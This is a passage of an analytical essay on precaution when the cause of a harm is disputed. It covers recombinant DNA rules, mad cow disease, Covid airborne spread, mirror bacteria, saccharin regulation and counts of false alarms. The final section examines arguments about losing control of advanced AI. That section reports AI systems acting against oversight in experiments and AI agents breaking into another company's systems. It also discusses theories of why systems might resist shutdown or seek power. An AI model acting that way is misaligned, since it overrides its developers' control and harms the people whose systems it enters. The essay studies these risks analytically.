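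NIH assigned these levels based on conjectures about harm. Researchers who cloned random pieces of frog DNA could use a P2 laboratory and crippled bacteria. Those who cloned random pieces of monkey DNA in the same bacteria needed P4, because a close relative of humans seemed more likely to carry a hidden virus that could infect people. This ranking of species was informed guesswork and would have been little use if the danger came from something other than a hidden virus. The crippled bacteria were a better safeguard because they protected against almost any harm that required the bacteria to live outside the laboratory, whether it came from a toxin, a tumour virus or something nobody had thought of.

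None of these precautions would show whether the feared mechanism was real, so NIH also tested it. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues chose polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and causes tumours in newborn rodents but is not known to harm people. They put the virus's complete DNA into crippled *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. If viral genes could escape from gut bacteria and start an infection, it would probably appear in these mice.

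The team reported in *Science* in March 1979 that none of the mice had caught the virus from the bacteria. The researchers also joined two copies of the viral DNA end to end and put them in a virus that infects bacteria. Injecting this virus infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* later that year that such experiments had not assessed all the risks. Their objection was reasonable, since one virus can't represent every possible gene. But the experiments did test the link that had worried Pollack, under conditions that favoured finding an infection.

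NIH had already begun to relax the guidelines in December 1978. Specialists in gut infections had concluded at a 1977 meeting that researchers were unlikely to turn the laboratory strain into an epidemic germ by accident. Biologists had also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so an unaltered animal gene in a bacterium would usually make no working protein. NIH had written the rules in steps, so it could relax them a step at a time, and by the early 1980s researchers could do most routine cloning in ordinary laboratories.

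Critics objected that scientists had judged their own case. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff said Asilomar was probably the first time that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade", and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The historian Luis Campos describes the meeting as "incredibly messy and human", and says participants did not start setting guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability (Ornes, 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). NIH then wrote the rules for research it funded.

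The criticism is fair about who took part and which subjects they discussed. It is less convincing about the level of containment, because outsiders with no grants at stake reached nearly the same answer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to review them. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research under NIH's guidelines with some extra safeguards.

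### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. They soon suspected that cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other cattle. Experts disputed whether people could catch it from beef. Doubters pointed out that Britons had been eating sheep with scrapie, a similar disease, for more than two centuries without apparent harm. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, they reasoned, it was probably just as harmless to people. Others replied that the agent might behave differently after crossing into cattle.

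A government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health. It added that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious." Together the two statements summarize a disputed mechanism well, but ministers and officials mostly repeated the first.

The government nevertheless took several sensible measures. In July 1988 it banned the suspect protein from feed for cattle and sheep. This was worth doing whether or not people could catch BSE, because the disease was killing cattle. In November 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord, spleen and several other cattle organs from human food in England and Wales. This offal ban would save lives only if people could catch BSE, but the organs were worth little and officials could easily have lifted the ban. The government also followed Southwood's advice to watch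 for changes in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human illness of the same family, and a surveillance unit opened in Edinburgh in 1990. The unit protected nobody directly, but it was the measure most likely to reveal whether people could catch BSE.

The bans relied on assumptions that turned out to be partly wrong. Officials believed that a cow had to eat a fair amount of infected material to fall ill, so they worried little about mills where traces of pig feed, which could still contain cattle protein, got into cattle feed. A later experiment showed that one gram of infected brain could infect a calf. More than 40,000 cattle born after the feed ban developed BSE. The list of forbidden organs came largely from research on scrapie, and later experiments found infectivity in nerve tissue near the spine that the list did not cover.

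Enforcement was a bigger problem. Removing a spinal cord from a carcass takes care, and a slaughterman who thinks the job pointless may leave pieces behind. On unannounced visits in 1995, inspectors found that nearly half of slaughterhouses were mishandling offal. Until December that year, companies could use machines to strip scraps of meat from cattle backbones, along with any cord still attached, and sell them for use in cheap products.

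A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote and feared an overreaction, so they ran what the inquiry called a campaign of reassurance. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. The inquiry found that the government never told the workers and inspectors who had to apply the offal ban that BSE might endanger people. They heard that beef was safe and that the offal rules were an extra precaution, and many treated them that way.

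On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the Edinburgh unit had found ten cases of a new form of CJD in unusually young people. The most likely explanation was that they had caught BSE before the offal ban. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week of the announcement, and the slaughter and compensation that followed cost billions of pounds.

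Nobody can say how many deaths from variant CJD better enforcement of the offal ban would have prevented, because the disease takes years to appear and many victims probably caught it in the 1980s. But Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 that about 280,000 infected cattle entered the food supply between the ban and the end of 1995. For people who ate those animals, protection depended on how carefully someone had removed the brain and spinal cord.

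The government could have told the public that the risk was probably small but might be very serious, and that this was why the offal ban mattered. That would have been consistent with Southwood's report. It might have hurt beef sales, which was why officials avoided it, but sales fell far more in 1996.

### Covid-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Everyone agreed that infected people breathed and coughed out the virus. WHO's advisers thought it travelled mainly in droplets heavy enough to fall to the ground within a metre or two, while aerosol scientists thought much of it travelled in particles small enough to float across a room and build up in stale air.

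WHO drew the line between droplets and aerosols at five micrometres, which made little physical sense. In still air, a particle of that size takes about half an hour to fall from head height, while one 100 micrometres wide takes about five seconds. Many particles that WHO classed as droplets could therefore stay in the air for minutes. Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton argued for airborne spread in an open letter in July 2020, supported by 239 scientists.

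The evidence on whether Covid was airborne was mixed. It spread less readily than measles, which everyone accepted as airborne, and most people who lived with a patient in the early months did not catch it. Researchers also found it hard to grow live virus from air samples. But droplets could hardly explain some outbreaks. At a choir practice in Washington State in March 2020, one singer with symptoms appears to have infected up to 52 of the 60 others, many of them well beyond droplet range.

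The two views implied different protections.

| Measure | If droplets cause most infections | If aerosols cause most infections |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one or two metres apart | Helps a lot | Helps, but not enough in a stuffy room |
| Plastic screens | Help | Do little, and may trap stale air |
| Disinfecting surfaces | May help | Does little |
| Surgical masks | Help | Help, though air leaks round the edges |
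| Tight-fitting respirators | Help | Help most |
| Opening windows or filtering the air | Does little | Helps a lot |

The Wells-Riley model, a standard model of airborne infection, shows how much ventilation could matter. The chance that a person in a well-mixed room becomes infected is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the average number of infectious doses each person inhales. Suppose one infected pupil breathes out 10 doses an hour, and each of 30 classmates inhales half a cubic metre of air an hour for two hours. With 100 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, d = 10 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 100 = 0.1. Each classmate then has a 9.5% chance of infection, so on average about three will catch the disease. With 400 cubic metres an hour, d falls to 0.025, and the expected number of infections drops below one. Moving the desks further apart makes no difference in this model, because it assumes that the air is evenly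 mixed.

Distance and masks were good early choices because they helped whether COVID-19 spread mainly by droplets or by aerosols, yet WHO did not recommend until June 2020 that the general public wear masks where the virus was spreading. Plastic screens were a poor choice because they were useful only if droplets caused most infections. The benefit of opening a window depended on aerosols mattering, but it cost almost nothing and was easy to reverse.

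WHO had a better reason for caution about recommending respirators. They were scarce in early 2020, and hospitals that treat a disease as airborne are also supposed to isolate patients in special rooms, which few hospitals had enough of. WHO could have openly cited these cost and supply problems while telling schools and offices to let in fresh air. Instead, it declared that the disease was not airborne, which discouraged the cheap measures as well as the expensive ones.

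More authorities could also have gathered evidence about the disputed link by comparing buildings with and without mechanical ventilation. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region. In 2022, the third year of the pandemic, they reported that infections were at least 74% less likely to spread in the 316 rooms with mechanical ventilation. Schools with ventilation systems may have differed in other ways, so a trial that assigned the equipment at random would have been more convincing.

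WHO changed its position slowly. In July 2020 it accepted that airborne spread was possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It described inhaled aerosols as a route of infection in April 2021 and used the word "airborne" on its website that December. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist, said on leaving in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. In April 2024 WHO replaced its terms. It now calls infectious particles of any size "infectious respiratory particles" and describes the diseases they transmit as spreading "through the air".

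### Mirror bacteria

The case for acting against mirror bacteria rests on theory alone. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of most of them. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms might become possible within 10 to 30 years and could be extraordinarily dangerous. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning, and two of the scientists restated the argument in Think Global Health. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes the scientists' conclusion that mirror organisms should not be created "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance".

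Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies to fit almost anything. He then found that the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect an invader and trigger a response, also depend on handed molecules. An infected person might therefore not respond in time.

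In Ornes's account, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at a 2019 workshop recommended research on mirror bacteria. John Glass, who took part, said that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. The US National Science Foundation then awarded two grants for the work, worth nearly $4 million in total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). One of the recipients, Kate Adamala, later signed the warning about mirror bacteria. The group behind the warning asked ecologists, immunologists and others to find a flaw in the argument before publishing it.

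Scientists who give up their own projects are at least not arguing from self-interest, as critics said the scientists at Asilomar were. But their agreement is less independent than one would expect from the number of signatures. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the early research on the danger, employs some of the people who developed the argument, and helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the main organisation now working on it. The US National Academies held a workshop on mirror biology at that fund's request and published a summary of the discussions instead of a consensus finding.

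Critics dispute different steps in the causal chain. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Others point out that some sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even on germs, and that the immune system recognises both. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". Uzoigwe, in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, proposes that such a bacterium would remain vulnerable to parts of the immune system.

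Mirror bacteria would be at a competitive disadvantage mostly because much of what bacteria eat is itself handed, and they could not digest all of it. In May, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026) modelled competition between natural and mirror microbes in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* and concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely in nature. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), all six of whom had helped to write the technical report, replied in July in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* that the models showed something else.

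This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the two groups' disagreement. In a hypothetical lake, for every 100 ordinary bacteria, 10 new ones appear and 10 die each day. Mirror bacteria find half as much food, so only 5 new ones appear per 100 each day. If predators and viruses that cannot attack mirror bacteria cause 7 of the 10 ordinary deaths, only 3 mirror bacteria per 100 die each day and their population grows. If they cause only 2 of those deaths, 8 mirror bacteria per 100 die each day and the population disappears.

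Agashe and colleagues point out that many of the models gave natural and mirror bacteria the same death rate, so the worse-fed kind was bound to lose. When the modellers added a predator that ate only natural bacteria, mirror bacteria could invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues thought this would happen mainly in damaged ecosystems or where predators were unusually powerful. Agashe and colleagues answer that predators, viruses and immune systems routinely cause much of the bacterial death in surface waters, fertile soils and animals' bodies.

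Those who argue that mirror bacteria could invade have the stronger case here. The other side's own models support them, and Pla-Mauri and colleagues, in a later abstract, dropped "highly unlikely" and wrote only that mirror life "might face severe limitations". But a model in which invasion is possible does not show that it is probable. Biologists can more usefully measure, in ordinary bacteria, what share of deaths comes from causes that a mirror bacterium would escape.

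Scientific bodies have mostly sided with the warning. Ornes reports that by April 2026 UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders had announced they would not pay for research leading to such cells. In its March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define "red lines". It judged the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

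On 20 July 2026, the United States prohibited federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) extends this to the "creation of mirror organisms". Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not forbid privately funded work, and forbidding it would take a new law. No government had passed such a law by that summer, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, and some scientists thought a ban premature. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical.

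A ban on making the organism does well on most of the four questions. It would work whether the danger was human infection, damage to ecosystems or deliberate misuse, and governments could lift it. It would also sacrifice little, because the hoped-for medicines are mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. If Zhu is right that mirror organisms are far out of reach, a ban is less urgent, but it would also prevent no work that anyone could do today, so even a small probability of catastrophe could justify it.

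A broader ban on mirror biology is harder to defend. Some scientists who accept the warning would also stop certain research that falls well short of creating a mirror organism, while Zhu argues that such research could lead to useful drugs. If stopping it is a mistake, patients could lose those drugs. The benefit of stopping it depends on how much more work it would take to create an organism, which is also in dispute. The rest of the American policy shows how widely a vague restriction can apply. Huxiu reports that 40 NIH projects suspended in 2025 as possibly dangerous remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, fears that the policy could be too lax or too strict.

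A ban will not test whether the feared mechanism is real. NIH could test its fears about recombinant DNA by feeding mice bacteria that carried polyoma virus DNA in a sealed laboratory, because polyoma was not a known danger to people. An equivalent test for mirror life would require someone to build the organism that might be dangerous. Researchers can still study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which would narrow the disagreement.

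Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments cannot plan to adapt as they learn, because there may be few reliable warning signs and by the first successful experiment it might already be too late to contain the organism. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to seek common limits with China. Because they start from the scientists' warning, they add no evidence that the danger is real, but their argument about timing is sound even if the danger is merely plausible. Glass says that none of the scientists behind the warning has thought of an effective enough countermeasure, and any countermeasure would have to work against an organism nobody has studied. The American policy requires a review at least every four years, so the government could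 relax the ban if the critics turn out to be right.

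## Reviewing the decision as evidence comes in

The American policy on mirror organisms requires a review at least every four years, but setting a date does not produce new evidence for officials to review. A useful review clause also names the disputed causal link, the study that would test it, who will pay for the study, and which results would lead officials to tighten or lift the measure.

Before a study starts, officials can work out which results would change their decision. Suppose they think a mechanism is 60% likely to be real. An experiment like the one described earlier would detect a real mechanism 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 8% of the time, so a negative result would lower the probability to about 25%. That would justify lifting a measure with an action threshold of 40%. A cheap warning label with a threshold of 10% should stay until a second, independent experiment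 was also negative. If nobody does this calculation in advance, whichever side dislikes the result can claim that the experiment was the wrong one to run.

### Temporary rules that lasted for decades

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure with most of these elements, described in eCFR's *Food Additives Permitted in Food or in Contact with Food*. If new but inconclusive findings raise doubts about an additive already in use, the agency can allow its use for a limited time while someone investigates. Unless the FDA does the studies itself, an interested party must show within 60 days that suitable studies are under way. Progress reports are due every January and July. If the work stalls or early results suggest a hazard, the agency withdraws permission. When the studies end, the FDA must either approve the additive or remove it from food.

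The procedure has no final deadline. Ahart (1977), in *Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Food Additives*, described the consequences to a Senate committee. In February 1972 the FDA gave saccharin, an artificial sweetener, interim permission until June 1973. It then extended the permission indefinitely, and in January 1977 tied it to the completion of studies in Canada. Red No. 2, a food dye, had a similar provisional listing that was meant to end by January 1963. The FDA postponed that date 14 times at the request of manufacturers and trade associations, then banned the dye in 1976 after new evidence linked it to malignant tumours in animals.

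Brominated vegetable oil, which keeps flavourings mixed into fruit drinks, had interim permission in 1977 and still had it in the 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA did not revoke that permission until 2024.

### Saccharin

The review of saccharin went well but took a long time. In the 1970s, researchers fed it to rats and then to their offspring, which were exposed from the womb onwards. In all three experiments of this kind, the offspring, especially the males, developed more bladder tumours. The rats' feed was up to 5% saccharin, the equivalent of about 800 diet drinks a day for a person.

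A small experiment needs such doses, absurd as they sound. If a chemical gave one rat in 1,000 cancer, a test on 100 rats would find no cases about 90% of the time. The same risk would cause 50,000 cases among 50 million people. In *Saccharin Risks* (1977), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that saccharin was a very weak carcinogen in animals and probably caused cancer in people. Estimates for people ranged up to several thousand cases a year, and the office warned that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

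The human evidence was reassuring but limited. In a British study of diabetics, who used more saccharin than most people, four died of bladder cancer, compared with an expected 5.8. But only about 23% of the survivors would have taken saccharin daily for ten years, and bladder cancer can take longer than that to appear. The office also listed unanswered questions, including why male rats were more sensitive than females.

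In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, because the Delaney clause forbade any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however weakly. In April the agency offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder, but not in prepared foods and drinks (American Heritage's *FDA targets saccharine*). Consumers and manufacturers protested to Congress. According to GAO's *Regulation of Cancer-Causing Food Additives* (1981), polls found that Americans supported banning such additives in general but opposed a ban on saccharin.

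The U.S. Congress's *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) blocked a ban on saccharin for 18 months and instead required a label stating that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". The health secretary had to ask the National Academy of Sciences for studies at government expense and report the results within 12 to 15 months. The secretary could also change or remove the label as knowledge improved.

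This review clause was better than most because it specified studies, who would pay for them, and dates. But it mainly required a review of existing information, so it did not fund an experiment on whether the rats' tumours were relevant to people. It also did not specify what result would end the label. In November 1978 the Academy called saccharin a "low-potency carcinogen" (NZPA-Reuter's *Saccharin ‘cancer risk’*). Congress kept the label and repeatedly extended its block on a ban, eventually to May 2002.

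European advisers chose a different measure on much the same evidence. *Re‐evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)* reports that in 1977 the EU's food committee endorsed a temporary limit of 2.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, though some members wanted saccharin kept out of ordinary food. For a 60-kilogram adult, the limit was 150 milligrams a day, about what American rules allow in one 12-ounce can of diet drink.

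Over the next two decades, researchers worked out why the rats fell ill. At high doses, sodium saccharin appears to bind to proteins in a rat's urine and help form crystals containing calcium phosphate. The crystals scratch the bladder lining, and tumours can arise as it repeatedly regrows. Male rats have unusually high levels of urinary protein, which may partly explain why they were more sensitive. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, a 2025 review, reports that saccharin did not increase tumours in its acid form or as a calcium salt. If the sweetener itself caused cancer, all three forms should have increased tumours.

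Human urine differs enough from rat urine that experts did not expect the same thing to happen in people. The Calorie Control Council, an industry group, cited this evidence in asking the US National Toxicology Program to remove saccharin from its list of likely carcinogens, where it had been since 1981. In 1997 the programme's outside advisers voted 4–3 against removing it, according to *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* by the consumer group CSPI. CSPI argued that saccharin had also caused tumours in other organs of laboratory animals, and that a large human study had linked artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer.

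The critics were right that explaining the rats' bladder tumours did not rule out other routes to cancer. Studies of people are more useful here because they would detect harm by any route. The National Toxicology Program's *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens* describes several such studies that found no clear link to bladder cancer but could not exclude a small extra risk for heavy users. The programme removed saccharin from its list in May 2000, and Congress repealed the label requirement that December.

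Other rules took even longer to change. EPA treated saccharin as hazardous waste until December 2010, though companies had petitioned it in 2003 (KUNC, *Saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage*, 2010). The FDA's interim permission for saccharin was still in force in July 2026. It is due to expire when the agency rules on "ongoing studies in Canada", the same research that led it to propose a ban in 1977.

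The label was a reasonable precaution in 1977, when nobody knew about the crystals. But the Office of Technology Assessment had already identified the male rats' sensitivity as a puzzle. If Congress had paid for research into it and agreed on what would count as an answer, the label might not have lasted 23 years.

### Why the deciding study often goes undone

Companies that benefit from a rule have little reason to pay for a study that might end it. The makers of Red No. 2 could keep selling their dye for as long as its safety was unresolved. When a product is restricted instead, its competitors adapt to the restriction and profit from it. Saccharin's label reduced its sales and helped other sweeteners (The Independent's *Saccharin taken off list of agents causing cancer*), so their makers had nothing to gain from showing that saccharin was safe.

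Public money does not reliably fill the gap. The European Environment Agency found that the EU had a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and had spent only about 3% of it on studying their possible hazards. Most European agencies cannot order a study that would settle a dispute, which is why Leist and colleagues wanted them to be able to order one on bisphenol A. The recombinant DNA rules were easier to relax partly because NIH both wrote them and paid for the experiments that tested them.

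A ban can also prevent researchers from collecting the evidence that would show whether it was necessary. When the National Toxicology Program cleared saccharin, Kenneth Olden, its director, cited decades of data on people who had used it. A complete ban in 1977 would have ended much of that exposure in the United States. The loss of such evidence is a poor reason to leave people exposed to a serious hazard, but regulators can limit the loss by following those already exposed before a ban begins and by comparing places that adopt one at different times.

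### Counting needless rules

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) is the main attempt to count false alarms. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile 88 cases that someone had called overregulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Their table sorts the cases as follows.

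| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned irradiated food, a corn disease and swine flu. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon after animal studies suggested harm, and for years it approved no new uses. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US agriculture department encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it expected a blight to ruin much of the crop again, but the expected loss did not occur.

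In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The US government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed it. The error came to light quickly because one winter was enough to test the forecast.

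Only saccharin and irradiation involved a disputed mechanism. Everyone knew that flu could kill people and that blight could kill corn. In those cases, officials were wrong about whether the danger would return.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their figures cannot support so broad a claim. Most of the 88 cases came from four works about health scares and overregulation. These works included weak examples, such as global warming and second-hand smoke, which lowered the share of cases that proved to be false alarms. The list also could not include obscure rules that nobody had complained about. Four out of 88 is therefore the share of published complaints that the reviewers upheld, and the share of precautionary rules that were needless remains unknown.

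The share of false alarms depends just as much on how a false alarm is defined. Proving that something is harmless is hard, and when Hansen and Tickner wrote, IARC had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If the 11 alarms that led to no regulation are left out, 4 of the remaining 77 count as false alarms, or 5%. If all 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 of 77, or 47%.

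Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling risks real on weak grounds, such as treating deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Some classifications do look odd. The 2013 list counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, but mad cow disease and the human illness it causes as unsettled. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other reviewers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so others could try.

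Even an accurate count of false alarms would not show whether regulators were too cautious. Suppose an agency adopts 20 warning labels, each based on a suspected mechanism that has a 20% chance of being real, and a label is worth adopting whenever that chance is above 10%. The agency should expect about 16 of the labels to prove needless, yet it was right to adopt all 20. An agency with very few false alarms may be requiring too much evidence before it acts.

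### Counting missed warnings

The best-known collection of ignored warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covered 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A second volume brought the total to 34 case studies, and the agency says only five of them describe precautionary action. One of the five is the EU's ban on beef hormones, although experts still dispute whether hormone residues in meat are dangerous.

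These histories are good evidence that governments can ignore sound warnings for decades, and of how companies help them do so. They cannot show how often warnings are sound, because the agency mostly chose hazards that had already proved real. Fourteen correct warnings could have come from 20 warnings or from 2,000. The agency asked industry for examples of needless precaution for its first volume and found none suitable, but that is weak evidence of how common needless precaution is, because it is hard to recognise even afterwards.

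| | Mechanism real | Mechanism not real |
|---|---|---|
| Officials act | The harm does not appear | The harm does not appear |
| Officials wait | People fall ill, and investigators find the old warnings | Nothing happens, and people forget the warning |

If officials act in time, a successful rule and a needless one can look the same, because the harm doesn't appear in either case. If they wait, historians study only the cases where waiting was a mistake. The agency fairly counters that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to identify, while the costs of inaction are delayed and spread among many people. Companies therefore have good reason to complain about a rule from the start, but its costs do not show whether it was necessary.

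A complete list of official decisions is a better place to look for errors than a collection of famous cases. The National Toxicology Program has removed nine substances from its list of known and likely carcinogens, which had 256 entries in 2021. It removed three because Americans were no longer exposed to them and six because the evidence no longer met the standard for listing. Two of the removals, those of saccharin and a plastics ingredient called ethyl acrylate, went through the formal procedure adopted in 1996, and in both cases an industry group had asked for the removal. The low rate of correction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that errors are rare, since a wrongly listed chemical that no company wants to defend could stay on the list indefinitely.

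A regulator facing a new dispute therefore cannot treat 5% as the chance of overreacting, or the agency's histories as a reason to believe the next warning. The histories are more useful for showing what can delay a correction, such as an open-ended extension or an unfunded study. To get a usable error rate, an agency would have to log every credible warning when it arrived, including those it decided to ignore, along with the experts' probabilities and the result that would prove them wrong.

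## What experts dispute about AI loss of control

Some AI researchers warn that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, with results as bad as human extinction. Others think this is practically impossible. As with mirror bacteria, nobody has observed the harm. But weaker AI systems than the ones people fear already exist, so researchers can study them for early steps in the causal chain.

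### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as general-purpose AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The report concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In "passive" loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer supervise it.

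Other definitions are broader. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, found that published definitions differ on whether loss of control must be permanent. The EU's code of practice for AI developers does not clearly require permanence. A US Senate bill is broader still, counting any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as extinction.

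In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to quite ordinary AI, and this has long been possible.

Experts who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether loss of control has happened, because they define it differently. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. That meets the Senate bill's definition, but not the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI stopped the agents within about two weeks. The dispute that matters most to regulators is about severe, active loss of control.

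### Five links

The argument that AI could cause such a disaster has five steps. Here, a system has an "aim" if its actions keep tending towards some result, whether or not it wants anything.

| Link | What most experts accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems become capable enough to escape control | Their abilities are growing quickly | Whether they will ever outmanoeuvre people who are trying to stop them |
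| 2. Training gives them aims their developers did not intend | Systems often learn to exploit flaws in how developers score them | Whether they acquire lasting aims that reach beyond the task |
| 3. They act against oversight | Some have done so in experiments | Whether the cause is the system's own aims or the experimenters' instructions |
| 4. People cannot regain control | Nobody has seen this happen | Whether security, monitoring and institutions would prevent it |
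| 5. The harm is extreme | Nobody has seen this either | Whether the result would be extinction or something much milder |

The first link concerns capability, or what a system can do, while the second and third concern propensity, or what it tends to do. A model that disables a monitoring program when someone tells it to has shown the capability but not the propensity. Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, opportunity. An AI system that manages cloud computers has many more chances to copy itself than one that answers customers' questions.

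### Why a system might resist control

Training can produce unintended aims in two ways. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal even when developers reward the right thing. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

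An agent that misses a coin is harmless, but the argument that such mistakes could become dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, a thesis the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. He argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. A system could therefore resist shutdown even if nobody had designed it to value its own survival, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

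Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, a system can either let someone switch it off or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. Suppose each of the ten outcomes gets a reward drawn at random from the same range. Being switched off will have the highest reward one time in ten, so staying on is best 90% of the time. With 99 other outcomes, staying on is best 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

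Critics accept the proof but question what it implies about real systems. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and rewarding a system for shutting down on request changes the odds that it will resist shutdown. The theorem also describes optimal behaviour, which training may not produce. Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that rewards reinforce whatever behaviour preceded them and need not create a system that pursues reward. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the broader thesis and found that agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping their options open, which falls far short of seizing power. Gallow found no such bias towards acquiring resources.

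*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Archer sees a contradiction in fearing a system that is intelligent enough to overpower humanity yet carries out a harmless request so literally that it ruins the world. A truly general intelligence, Archer argues, would notice the absurdity and question the request. But a system could understand what someone meant and still not act on it, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what Parliament intended and still use a loophole. Archer's argument therefore counts against scenarios in which the machine fails to see the problem, but much less against those in which it sees the problem and carries on.

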